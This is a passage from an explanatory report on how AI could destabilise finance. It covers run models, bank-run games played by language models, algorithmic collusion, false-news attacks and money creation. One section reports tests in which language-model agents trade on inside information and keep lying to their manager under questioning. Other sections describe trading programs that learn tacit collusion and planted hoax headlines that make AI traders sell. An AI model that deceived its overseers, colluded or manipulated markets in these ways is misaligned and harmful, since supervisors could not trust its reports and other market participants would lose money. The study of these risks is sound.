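Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud soon disputed the estimated rise in n. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), they studied the same contract and found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. The results differ mainly because of how long each model lets an event go on causing others. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades quickly. Hardiman and colleagues fitted two months of data at a time and let the influence fade much more slowly.

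Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data to show that the rise could come from the method. In these data, n was always 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions changed. Short windows still gave values of n that were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the original estimates. Many of the slower traders' reactions came after the half-hour window had closed, and more fell inside it as traders became faster.

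Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) with an artificial market of their own. No event in it triggered any other, so the true n was 0, but the market switched between busy and quiet periods. Fitting the Hawkes model to this data gave an n close to 1, because events that happen in the same busy period look as though they caused one another. Filimonov and Sornette stood by their estimates of 0.7 to 0.8.

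In *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the rising estimates with a simpler method and concluded that any such measure must account for the time scale. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes the disagreement without settling it.

Both groups agree that reactions within minutes have increased, but they disagree about whether the total number of reactions has. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, automation sped up an old process, and the market has operated near n = 1 since at least 1998 without reactions growing out of control. If Filimonov and Sornette are right, the market became more reactive as programs took over trading, but n stayed below 1 even during the flash crash. Neither result suggests that faster trading alone makes reactions grow without limit.

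### Why prices usually recover

High-frequency traders often help to stop sudden price moves. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes in a sample of shares. On average, high-frequency traders bought when others were driving a price down and sold when others were driving it up. But when several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. So they help least in the kind of widespread fall that could threaten the financial system, and the flash crash fits this pattern.

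Prices recovered quickly after the 2010 flash crash because nothing had happened to make American companies worth 5% less. Investors with money to spend could see that shares were cheap, and the pause in trading gave them a few seconds to place orders. The programs involved also followed fairly simple rules, and it is harder to predict how systems that learn from one another would behave in the same position.

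The much smaller jumps don't always reverse. In the data of Henrichs and colleagues, a few prices recovered after a single trade, but most initially stayed at or near their new level, and many had recovered only partly after 50 to 100 trades. This is less worrying than it sounds, because 100 trades in a heavily traded share can take very little time, and a company whose share price stays 1% lower has suffered no lasting harm.

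Speed may even have limited the damage on 6 May, because the Dow had regained much of its loss by the close, and lenders and exchanges commonly work out what borrowers owe them only once or twice a day. If prices had stayed at their lowest level overnight, funds with borrowed money would have faced demands for cash the next morning. The forced selling could have gone on for days after the programs that started the fall had finished trading.

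## What happens when similar AI systems sell or withdraw together

The trading programs in the flash crash followed different rules, and most of them sold because prices had already begun to move. AI systems could also sell together before any price moves, because they reached the same conclusion from the same news. They could also empty a bank or an investment fund by withdrawing money at the same time.

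Whether that ends in a crisis depends on what each investor expects the others to do. A depositor may leave her money in a shaky bank as long as everyone else does. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) reduces the options at the start of a crisis to two, run or stay. It is best to run if the crisis comes and to stay otherwise, so each investor benefits from guessing what the majority will do and doing it first.

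### The choice to run or stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised May 2025) models investors' choice between running, meaning selling or withdrawing, and staying. If a crisis comes, those who ran are better off than those who stayed by an amount c. If it doesn't, they are worse off by b − c, the profit they gave up by not staying. With c = 1 and b = 2, for example, both amounts are 1, so an investor should run if they think a crisis is more likely than not. In general, an investor should run if they put the chance of a crisis above 1 − c/b.

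That chance depends on how strong the financial system is. A simple measure of strength is the share of their combined money that investors can withdraw before the system fails. Each investor estimates this share slightly wrongly, and those with the lowest estimates withdraw their money.

A share m of the investors are AI systems, and those that run always get out in time. Humans who run get out with probability p, and the rest are stuck with everyone who stayed. So if a share s of all investors tries to run, the share of the money that actually leaves is

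s × [(1 − m)p + m]

Now take an investor whose estimate leaves him undecided. He can't tell whether he is among the most worried investors or the least worried, so for all he knows s could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that withdrawals exceed the system's strength is then 1 − strength / [(1 − m)p + m]. He is undecided only if this equals 1 − c/b, and solving for the strength gives

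threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

If the system is weaker than this, enough investors run to cause the crisis they were afraid of.

### Speed, sharper signals and shared information

Under the formula, faster investors make a crisis more likely. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and a human who runs has a 60% chance of getting out in time. With no AI investors, a crisis occurs if the system's strength is below 0.30. That threshold rises to 0.40 if AI replaces half of the investors and to 0.50 if it replaces all of them. If the strength were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing all of them would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%.

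The whole increase comes from human slowness. People who try to leave and fail keep their money in the system, which helps to support it. If p were 0.9, a complete switch from humans to AI would raise the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50, and if p were 1 it would change nothing. Danielsson and Uthemann assume the speed advantage rather than measure it, so their model can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real market. They also assume that every AI trader that runs gets out, however many try at once, but a real bank or market may not be able to serve them all. If the assumed speed advantage is roughly right, though, slow official help becomes a bigger problem, and Danielsson suggests in his slides emergency lending that starts automatically.

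AI traders may also estimate the system's strength more accurately. The size of the errors doesn't appear in the formula, so greater accuracy alone doesn't move the threshold, but it does make investors react more abruptly. Suppose that all investors are AI systems, the threshold is 0.50 and the true strength is 0.55. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.10 in either direction, a quarter of the investors estimate a strength below 0.50 and run needlessly. If the error is at most 0.01, nobody runs. At a true strength of 0.45, 25% of the money would stay in place if investors had the rougher estimates, but they would all run if they had the more accurate ones.

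Shared information is more worrying, because errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. With a strength of 0.55 and independent errors of up to 0.10, as before, a quarter of investors run and take out 25% of the money, and the system survives. If all the AI systems rely on a single estimate instead, there is a three in four chance that none of them runs and a one in four chance that an error in that estimate makes them all run and the system collapses.

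Shared estimates can also make the outcome impossible to predict. The threshold exists only because investors are unsure what the others have seen. If they all know that they have the same reading of 0.55, each does best to run if the others run and to stay if the others stay. This problem has long been known from models of bank runs. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, point out that in such models anything everybody notices can set off a run, even if it has no bearing on the bank, and that supervisors can't test a bank against such an event. Adding small private errors to investors' readings makes the outcome predictable again in the model, but the prediction depends on the assumptions about who knows what.

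AI traders may well have much in common. Danielsson notes that a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, supply the leading models, and another handful, such as Bloomberg and S&P, supply the financial data. He also thinks people have a steadying influence because they differ from one another more than AI systems do. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same worry in November 2026 about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

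### A program that learns to leave too early

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in the position of these investors. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a game about a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and has to sell assets when they ask for it back. Investors can leave early for a smaller but certain payment, or stay for a possibly larger one. Selling assets in a hurry costs the fund money, so the reward for staying shrinks as more investors leave.

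The experiments compared two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of the game, try both options over many simulated rounds and gradually favour whichever has paid better. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, read a written description of the game and reason about what to do. The experiments varied how much information the investors had about the economy and how risky the final payment was, and compared their decisions with what economic theory recommends.

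The Q-learning programs left too early, especially when the outcome was uncertain, and they tended to leave together. Kazinnik explains in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that they learn the wrong lesson when staying sometimes pays nothing. In a simplified example with invented numbers, leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 2.4 half of the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 1.2. A program that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result could start with the correct value for staying, 1.2, and still lower it to 0.6 after a single payoff of zero. Leaving then has the higher estimated value, and the program can't correct its estimate for staying unless it tries staying again.

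The language models made decisions closer to the theory. They withdrew more often as the fund's assets became harder to sell, which is reasonable, and they coped well with uncertainty. But in the same situation, some withdrew and others stayed. Kazinnik considers them safer for financial stability, though less predictable. In the version the European Central Bank published in May 2026, the researchers conclude that the type of algorithm is itself a source of instability, because programs with the same goal in the same situation produced very different results.

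The Q-learning programs each learned alone, and nobody told them to copy one another, but they made the same mistake because they learned in the same way. A firm that trains a trading program on its own profits is probably building something closer to Q-learning than to a chatbot. Changing how the program learns from zero payoffs might correct this error, as Kazinnik suggests, but the firm would first have to notice it.

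### Language models in a crowd

A Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee (2025) is also fairly reassuring about language models. It repeated a well-known herding experiment, previously done with financial professionals, in which participants have private information about an asset and can also see what others have done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. "Information cascades", in which participants ignore their own information and follow the crowd, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

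But AI systems can act alike without herding in this sense. The experiment gave participants separate pieces of information, so those who trusted their own would often disagree. A thousand AI traders reading the same news feed might all sell even if each one ignored the others. According to the 2026 paper, using many different models would not fully solve the problem. Agents built on different models can still come to move together through the environment where they interact, particularly if they defer to one another more under stress. The paper suggests dividing agents into groups that operate in separate environments.

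Newer models did much worse in a game where each withdrawal does damage. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put seven models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, in charge of deposits at a simulated bank. The same model plays all fifteen depositors in a game, which lasts up to twelve rounds. The depositors can't communicate, but they can see how much money left the bank in the previous round.

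The bank in this game is sound as long as enough depositors stay. A depositor who waits until the end gets 1.114 per unit deposited, and one who withdraws gets 1. The bank has little cash, so it soon has to sell long-term assets, which would have been worth 1.131 at the end, for 0.85. If all deposits were the same size, the bank could pay out eight depositors and still cover what it owed the other seven, but a ninth withdrawal would make it insolvent.

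The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games (77%). Both GPT models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash each lost all five of their games. The bank survived every game with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but that success did not carry over to a second game, in which creditors decide whether to renew a loan. DeepSeek failed all five times in that game, while Claude succeeded in three. Across all seven models, 83% of the loan games ended in default, usually before the borrower's first assets had come due.

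Some of this comes from the design. Depositors reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer drew the decision from it. A depositor who reports only 7% in every round has a 58% chance of leaving at some point in twelve rounds, and if all fifteen did that, almost nine would leave on average. So the bank could fail even if depositors nearly always preferred to stay. But the models reported much higher probabilities than that, and their average rose towards 53%. The instructions may have encouraged this by warning that heavy withdrawals could be a sign of higher risk.

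Fu and colleagues also chose numbers that made failure likely if depositors did not cooperate. When they retested four of the models with a bank that had more cash and better assets, it still failed in 17 of 20 games. The results show that models which reason well about their own interests can cause a bank to fail even when all of them would have profited from keeping it open. The game has no deposit insurance and no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

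In the bank game, each withdrawal weakens the bank, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw is often right to withdraw first. In the herding experiment, other people's trades only reveal what those people know, and a careful reasoner can discount them. This difference may explain why language models looked calm in the herding experiment but withdrew their deposits in the bank game.

Fu and colleagues found that letting the depositors form coalitions whose members bound themselves to leave their money in the bank cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Having the bank pay for such promises cut it only to 46%, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. In both the bank and loan games, success depended on how many committed early. When more than 45% had committed within three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when no more than 10% had.

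*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) examined trading rather than withdrawals. It filled a simulated market with AI traders and found that they had human-like biases but turned their expectations into trades more directly than people do. People who expect prices to fall often don't sell. If AI traders act on such expectations more reliably, the same fall in expectations would produce more selling.

### AI agents that move deposits

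Most bank customers rarely move their money, and banks depend on this. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's warning, in a November 2026 speech, that an AI agent managing a customer's account could detect a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

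Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender that failed in March 2023, asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, according to a Federal Reserve finding cited by Fu and colleagues. Spread over 24 hours, that is about $28 million a minute. If AI agents had made the same requests within ten minutes, the rate would have been $4 billion a minute. The bank failed anyway, so faster withdrawals would not have changed the outcome. Speed could matter more for a sound bank that needs a few hours to borrow against its assets.

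Depositors carried out that run through online banking and social media, without AI agents. Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 American banks had run-like outflows that month, mostly because a few large depositors withdrew their money from banks with weak finances. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, p was probably already high for these customers, so AI could raise it less. Household savers are slower, so agents would change their behaviour more, but insurance protects most of them from losing their deposits.

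Rajan and Ruaño also simulated the events of 2023, using a language model to stand in for human depositors who read one another's posts. In the simulation, uninsured depositors withdrew at substantially higher rates than insured ones. More connections between a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances stayed the same. The risk to other banks rose abruptly once enough information spread from one bank's depositors to another's. These results concern simulated people, but a network of AI agents that watch one another could have similar tipping points.

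Deposit insurance doesn't stop AI agents from moving money to earn higher interest. Suppose a bank pays 1% on $100 billion in deposits while customers could get 4% elsewhere. If agents move the money whenever they find a better rate, the bank must either match the 4%, which costs an extra $3 billion a year, or lose deposits. Many of its loans may still pay the low rates it agreed to years ago. Agents that move money only to get their owners a better rate could therefore weaken the bank, which would give other agents a reason to withdraw deposits too.

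How soon this could happen is uncertain. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make a mass movement of deposits unlikely any time soon. Customers first have to trust an agent with their money, and banks have to give it access to their accounts. Barr said that large banks already see agents trying to act in customers' accounts and can't always tell whether the customer has agreed, but he named no banks and gave no figures. He wants banks to verify the agent's identity and the customer's consent to each action. Requiring customers to approve every transfer would restore some of the human delay, although approving one on a phone takes only a few seconds.

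### How much AI decides today

These risks depend on m, the share of investors that are AI systems, which looks small for now. According to figures from Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, reported in The Brussels Times, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers said in a 2026 survey that they let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously. Danielsson's slides from December 2025 likewise say that AI in finance mostly assists people, who make the decisions, with some movement towards letting AI act under supervision.

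Putting m = 0.05 into the earlier example raises the crisis threshold from 0.30 to 0.31. This is only a rough guide, because 5% of managers may control much more or much less than 5% of the money, and some let AI make recommendations without letting it trade. The share could also rise quickly. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England expects the financial system to operate more autonomously before long, with AI agents making payments for consumers and carrying out trading strategies.

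Counting autonomous systems also misses part of the problem. A fund manager who asks an AI model for advice and places the order himself adds nothing to m. If thousands of managers ask the same model about the same bad news, they may still receive similar answers and sell on the same afternoon. They would be slower than AI traders but share the same errors, and a survey about AI authority would count them all as human.

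## AI systems that collude, manipulate markets or attack banks

Traders who all sell at once harm the market and usually lose money. Other conduct that harms a market is profitable, and an AI system that learns only from its profits may discover such conduct even if no one intends it to.

### How two programs learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which trading programs learn to behave much like a cartel. Each round has a new asset, and two programs know its true value. Some other traders place random orders, and others ignore news and buy whenever the price looks low. A dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of the programs' orders and the random orders. Once the true value is revealed, each program earns the difference between that value and the price on every unit it bought.

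Suppose, using invented numbers, that the asset is usually worth 100 but is worth 112 this round, and that every unit the two programs buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4, the price reaches 108, and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 in total. If each buys only 3, the price stops at 106 and each earns 6 per unit, or 18 in total. But either could then cheat by buying 4, earning 20 and leaving the other with 15. A human cartel would need an agreement to prevent this cheating.

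The programs can't make one. They don't see each other's orders or even know whom they are trading against. Each observes only the previous round's price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's true value. They use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the mutual fund experiment, and keep an estimate of how well each order size pays in each situation. After every round, a program updates one estimate:

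new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The last term makes a program take account of how today's order affects tomorrow's market. Each program has 46,500 estimates to learn, one for each combination of 3,100 possible situations and 15 order sizes.

In a market with little random trading, the programs learn to punish cheating. At first both place large orders, which earn less and less as they compete. Their estimates of what large orders earn fall until small orders look better in rounds that follow a modest price move. Once both place small orders, the next price move is modest too, so they keep placing them. After a large price move they return to large orders, which costs them both money. In the illustration, cheating gains 2 in one round, but each round of punishment costs 2, so cheating loses money if the punishment lasts more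 than one round.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the price once. The programs did not react to a very small disturbance, but after a larger one they traded aggressively in the next round and less aggressively in the round after. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

In a market with a lot of random trading, prices reveal too little for punishment to work, but the programs still avoid large orders. A large order sometimes loses heavily because random traders happen to push the price the same way. The program then stops trying large orders, the same error that made Q-learning programs leave the mutual fund too early. A lucky profit distorts the program's estimates for less time, because the program repeats the order and soon learns what it usually earns. In this market, both programs profit from the error. Dou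 and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through this error "artificial stupidity".

In their main low-noise example, the programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or roughly 10% above the competitive level. The extra profit came at other traders' expense. More collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. In the illustration, the price moves only 6 of the 12 points toward the true value, instead of 8.

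Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have no agreement and no intent. This is a fair objection to the word, especially for the programs that are only making a mistake. But the behavior still makes prices less accurate, and competition law may be unable to address it because the law relies on evidence of communication or shared intent. Limiting the programs' memory might not help. Dou and colleagues think it could prevent the punishment of cheats but make the learning error worse.

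Small orders lead to modest price moves, which in turn lead to small orders. This loop settles down, and even the punishment fades. After one medium-sized disturbance, the price moved further in the second round than in the first, so the gain was briefly above 1, but then the reaction weakened.

Collusion endangers financial stability indirectly. Suppose it left the market 10% less able to absorb sales by the hypothetical fund with a leverage of 10. The gain of the fund's fire sale would rise from 0.45 to 0.5, and the total price drop would grow from about 1.8% to 2%. The change is small because the gain is still far from 1.

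### Profiting from instability

Hall worries about an imagined system, which he calls "Flo", that predicts what other traders are about to do. A system that looks for underpriced assets loses money when buyers and sellers suddenly change their behaviour, but Flo can profit from the change. If it expects a fund to be forced to sell, it can sell first and buy back later at a lower price. Its sales push the price down further and may force the fund to sell more. Flo might therefore learn that instability offers the biggest profits, and that it can gain by making shocks worse.

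This would be a real loop, and it would strengthen an existing one. In the fire-sale example with a gain of 0.45, suppose Flo's sales lowered the price by another 0.25% for every 1% it fell. The gain would rise to 0.7, and a 1% shock would cause a total fall of 3.3% instead of 1.8%. Flo has to buy the assets back to collect its profit, which pushes the price up again, but by then some funds may be bankrupt.

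People might not foresee this, because Flo would have no reason to behave this way on an ordinary day. The simulations by Dou and colleagues don't test Hall's idea, because each asset lasts for one round and nobody is forced to sell. Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes to later research.

Human traders can also profit from making a fall worse. British regulators address this with rules against market abuse, and Hall thinks developers could train trading systems to follow those rules, with managers held responsible for any breach. He also wants tests of whether a system is complying or has only learned not to get caught.

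### Insider trading in a simulated firm

One well-known test of this kind, designed by Scheurer and colleagues, puts a language model in charge of a firm's investments. The model receives a tip about an unannounced merger, which would be illegal to trade on, and then has to report to its manager. Christine Lagarde, who also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), cited a similar result in a September 2026 speech, according to The Brussels Times, in which an AI model had traded on inside information and hidden its reasons from its manager.

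In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven models that anyone can download. The public advice was to hold the shares, and the researchers did not instruct the models to use the tip or lie about it. They varied the instructions from "ethical" to "ruthless" and varied the pressure, for example by threatening the firm's survival or changing the risk of detection. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others one agent gathered information, a second recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported it.

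Single agents traded illegally on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Single agents also concealed the reason for the trade and kept up the deception under direct questioning in 31.0% of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. Working in a team mainly made the trade itself more likely. After trading, single agents and teams were almost equally likely to keep lying about it (88% and 91%).

These averages depend on the mix of instructions, and two of the four sets pushed the models towards profit or ruthlessness. But even teams with ethical instructions kept up the deception in 80% of runs when the firm's survival was at stake. Training the models on general examples of honesty, with guidance from a smaller model already trained this way, cut this to 3%. None of the examples involved insider trading, which suggests that the problem is fairly easy to reduce, at least in these models.

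All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. A newer but looser comparison is *MemeEconomy* (2026), in which AI agents compete for points by choosing memes, some of them harmful. The agents called 81 of 92 memes harmful when they judged them on their own. Inside the market and under pressure to survive, they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. Agents that chose more of the most harmful memes lost points.

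For financial stability, the agent's lying is more worrying than its insider trade. The trade cheats whoever sold the shares, but it does not start a loop and may even move the price towards the level it will reach after the announcement. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects AI agents in the near future to work mostly under human supervision and within fixed limits. A supervisor who approves each trade is a weak safeguard if the agent lies about its reasons for trading.

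### What the simulations leave out

Real trading firms have more than one rival, and collusion generally became weaker when Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs from two to nine. Their programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take about 5.5 hours to 19 months at a thousand rounds a second. A real market also doesn't reveal an asset's true value after every round. Firms can get around both problems by training programs in simulated markets first. It is less clear whether programs trained separately by different firms would cooperate when they traded in the same market.

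Simulated traders also face no real surveillance or punishment. In the insider-trading test, the instructions state the risk of detection, and the only investigator is a manager asking questions. Real market regulators can look for unusual purchases before a merger without asking the buyer to explain them. Firms that face fines and managers who could lose their careers also have reasons to restrict a system that keeps breaking the rules. Surveillance and punishment work better against insider trading than against programs that hold back their orders, because placing a small order is legal.

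Language models may also recognise a published experiment. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a well-known experiment on price bubbles. Most of the leading or near-leading models it tested showed signs of familiarity with the original or its main result, though none reproduced the human results exactly. A model's behaviour in a famous test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in situations it has not read about.

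### False news

Attackers can manipulate a trading system by planting false news in what it reads. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell for a few minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave current language models acting as traders a version of that tweet with one name changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of its decisions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The lower rate apparently came from recall of the 2013 event rather than an assessment of the claim.

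Some models were misled more often than others. After a tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions, DeepSeek in 25%, and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. When models did sell in response to a headline, they typically sold all or nearly all of their shares.

A false headline is a shock, and whether it starts a loop of further selling depends on how traders react to the fall in price. The three models reacted differently. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money. Models that buy after a fall weaken the loop, so a hoax that made every AI trader sell once would not necessarily make them sell again. Buyers also have a good reason to return once the news turns out to be false.

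A false rumour that a bank is failing is dangerous because it can come true. If enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which can cause the failure they feared. Proving the rumour false afterwards will not recover those losses. AI makes such rumours cheaper to produce, and depositors' own AI agents could act on them before the bank has published a denial.

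### Cyberattacks and suppliers

Criminals can also attack a bank's computers. Lagarde pointed to tests in which the latest AI models completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack that models from late 2025 could only partly complete. The ESRB has warned that the time between the first use of a software flaw and widespread automated attacks on it could shrink from weeks to hours. A bank that needs five days to test and install a fix would usually be safe if it had weeks, but exposed if it had only hours.

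If many banks use the same faulty software, an automated attack could hit them all within hours. This would be a very large shock, but it would become a feedback loop only if damage at one bank caused more damage elsewhere. That could happen if attackers used passwords stolen from one bank to break into others. If each break-in led to more than one further break-in on average, the attack would keep growing until banks closed the gap or attackers ran out of vulnerable targets. Customers locked out of one bank might also withdraw money from others. Better models can also help banks find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The ESRB wants the defences around critical financial systems reviewed and updated.

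Banks can lose access to an AI system without any attack. In June 2026, an American export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off European users. One model came back weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted. Lagarde used the case to illustrate Europe's dependence on a few models, developed mainly in the United States and China.

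An interruption like this isn't self-reinforcing, because losing one model doesn't cause the loss of the next, but it could strengthen other feedback loops. If AI systems normally bought shares when prices fell, their sudden absence would leave forced sellers with fewer buyers. That effect would probably be small today, because few asset managers let AI trade autonomously. The more immediate problem would be disruption to ordinary work, such as checking borrowers or managing cash. A bank could continue slowly if its staff still knew how to do this work, but otherwise it might have to stop lending until access returned.

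## Whether AI could make money, credit or spending run away

Most money starts as a bank loan, so the amount of money in the economy would shrink if every bank stopped lending for months. AI could in theory push money and spending out of control in either direction. It could lead banks to lend far too much, speed up a collapse of the existing money supply, or replace so many workers that firms run short of customers.

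### How a loan becomes money

When a bank lends someone 100, it usually creates new money by adding 100 to the borrower's account, rather than handing over cash or another customer's savings. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) corrects the common belief that banks can lend only what savers have already deposited. At the end of 2013, bank deposits made up 97% of the money held by British households and companies.

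With invented numbers, and leaving out interest, the loan changes the bank's balance sheet like this:

| | Before the loan | After the loan | After repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to customers | 950 | 1,050 | 950 |
| Reserves at the central bank | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total assets** | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Customers' deposits | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| The bank's own capital | 100 | 100 | 100 |

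Repayment destroys the money again. The bank takes 100 out of the borrower's account and cancels the loan.

Several things limit how much more the bank can lend, although nothing in the table does. If it lends another 100, the borrower will probably use the money to buy something from a person who uses a different bank. The first bank then has to send 100 in reserves to the second, but it has only 50. It must attract new deposits or borrow to cover the rest, and it pays interest either way.

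Reserves and cash together are called base money, and only the central bank can create it. In normal times the central bank sets an interest rate and supplies as many reserves as banks want at that rate. When it raises the rate, banks charge more for loans and fewer people want them. A firm that expects a new machine to earn 7% a year will borrow at 5% but not at 8%.

Capital also limits lending. The loan raises this bank's leverage from 10 to 11. If regulators capped leverage at 11, the bank could make no more loans until it earned or raised more capital. The public also has some control over the amount of money, since a person who receives newly created money may use it to pay off an old loan, which destroys the money.

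### Lending that feeds on rising prices

A lending boom can enlarge itself because lenders accept houses and other assets as security. Suppose a town's houses are worth 1,000 in total, lenders will lend up to 80% of a house's value, and every extra 10 spent on houses raises their prices by 1%. A 1% rise in prices adds 10 to the value of the houses, so owners can borrow another 8. If they borrow half of that and spend it on more houses, prices rise by another 0.4%. Each rise causes another 0.4 times as large, which is a loop gain of 0.4, so the first 1% eventually becomes about 1.7%.

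AI could raise the gain by making borrowing effortless. If an automated lender revalued every house each night and offered the owner the difference, and everyone accepted, the gain would be 0.8 and the total rise 5%. If lenders also became confident enough to lend the full value of a house, the gain would reach 1. These numbers are illustrative, and few people would spend all of a bigger mortgage on more houses.

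An AI system can approve a loan in seconds, but it can't supply the capital the bank needs to make it. This limit loosens in a boom, when banks earn good profits and can easily sell new shares or pass their loans on to investment funds. The need for reserves also matters less when all banks expand together. As McLeay and his co-authors point out in the same Bank of England (2014) article, a bank that loses deposits to its competitors then regains some from their new loans. Banks might all expand at once because they believe lending has become safer, which some economists think happened before the 2008 crisis. Similar AI credit models, trained on the same calm years, could lead many banks to wrongly believe this at the same time.

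The central bank can still raise interest rates until people stop wanting to borrow, and it has an obvious reason to if the new money pushes up consumer prices. Most hyperinflations happened because governments kept paying their bills with newly created base money, which commercial banks cannot create, with or without AI. A boom that raises the prices of houses and shares but not groceries is harder to control, because a central bank that looks mainly at consumer prices may react too late. Most of the damage then comes when the boom ends.

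### How the money stock collapsed in 1929–33

Between August 1929 and March 1933, the American money stock fell by about a third. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), the classic account, describes a series of banking panics in which more than a fifth of the country's commercial banks suspended business. Base money grew over the same period, but deposits collapsed because fear led customers to want cash and banks to want more reserves.

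In a small invented example, banks have deposits of 100 and aim to keep 10% of that, or 10, in reserves. Customers then withdraw 2 in banknotes. This leaves the banks with deposits of 98 but reserves of only 8, which are enough for deposits of 80. To get back to 10%, they collect repayments on old loans and make no new ones until deposits have fallen by another 18. The public is left with 80 in deposits and 2 in cash, or 82 in all. A central bank could have prevented the whole contraction by lending the banks 1.8 in new reserves at the start.

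Less money meant less spending, and consumer prices fell by roughly a quarter. To repay $100, a borrower then had to sell goods that would once have brought in about $133. More borrowers defaulted, more banks failed, and more depositors asked for cash.

Friedman and Schwartz blame the Federal Reserve, which could have supplied the missing reserves and mostly didn't. In October 1931, after Britain left the gold standard, the New York Fed raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to keep gold from leaving the country. The economist Peter Temin later argued that, at least early in the Depression, spending fell first and brought the money stock down. If he is right, extra reserves would have helped less, and the government would have had to support spending directly.

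AI agents could start a bank run much faster, but they are less suited to causing this kind of collapse because they have no use for banknotes. An agent that leaves one bank normally moves its money to another, and the reserves go with it. The first bank may fail, but the banking system as a whole keeps the same amount of deposits and reserves. Trouble would spread if the banks that received the reserves refused to lend them on, but the central bank could then replace the lost reserves. The United States has also introduced deposit insurance since the American collapse, which took three and a half years. An AI system could shorten the panics, but the collapse would be repeated only if officials also left banks short of reserves long after the panic had become obvious.

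### A spiral of layoffs

The spending version became famous in February 2026 through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, wrote as an imagined report from June 2028. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have helped cause that week's fall in share prices, although Citrini had labelled it a scenario, not a prediction.

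In the story, AI gets better, so companies lay off office workers. The workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them earn less and replace more staff with AI to protect their profits. By June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. Citrini calls this a negative feedback loop "with no natural brake", using "negative" to mean harmful, though it is a positive loop in the sense used so far.

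Finance then makes matters worse. Former high earners struggle to pay their mortgages, part of a $13 trillion market. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders. Some of the losses fall on life insurers that had invested customers' savings in those loans.

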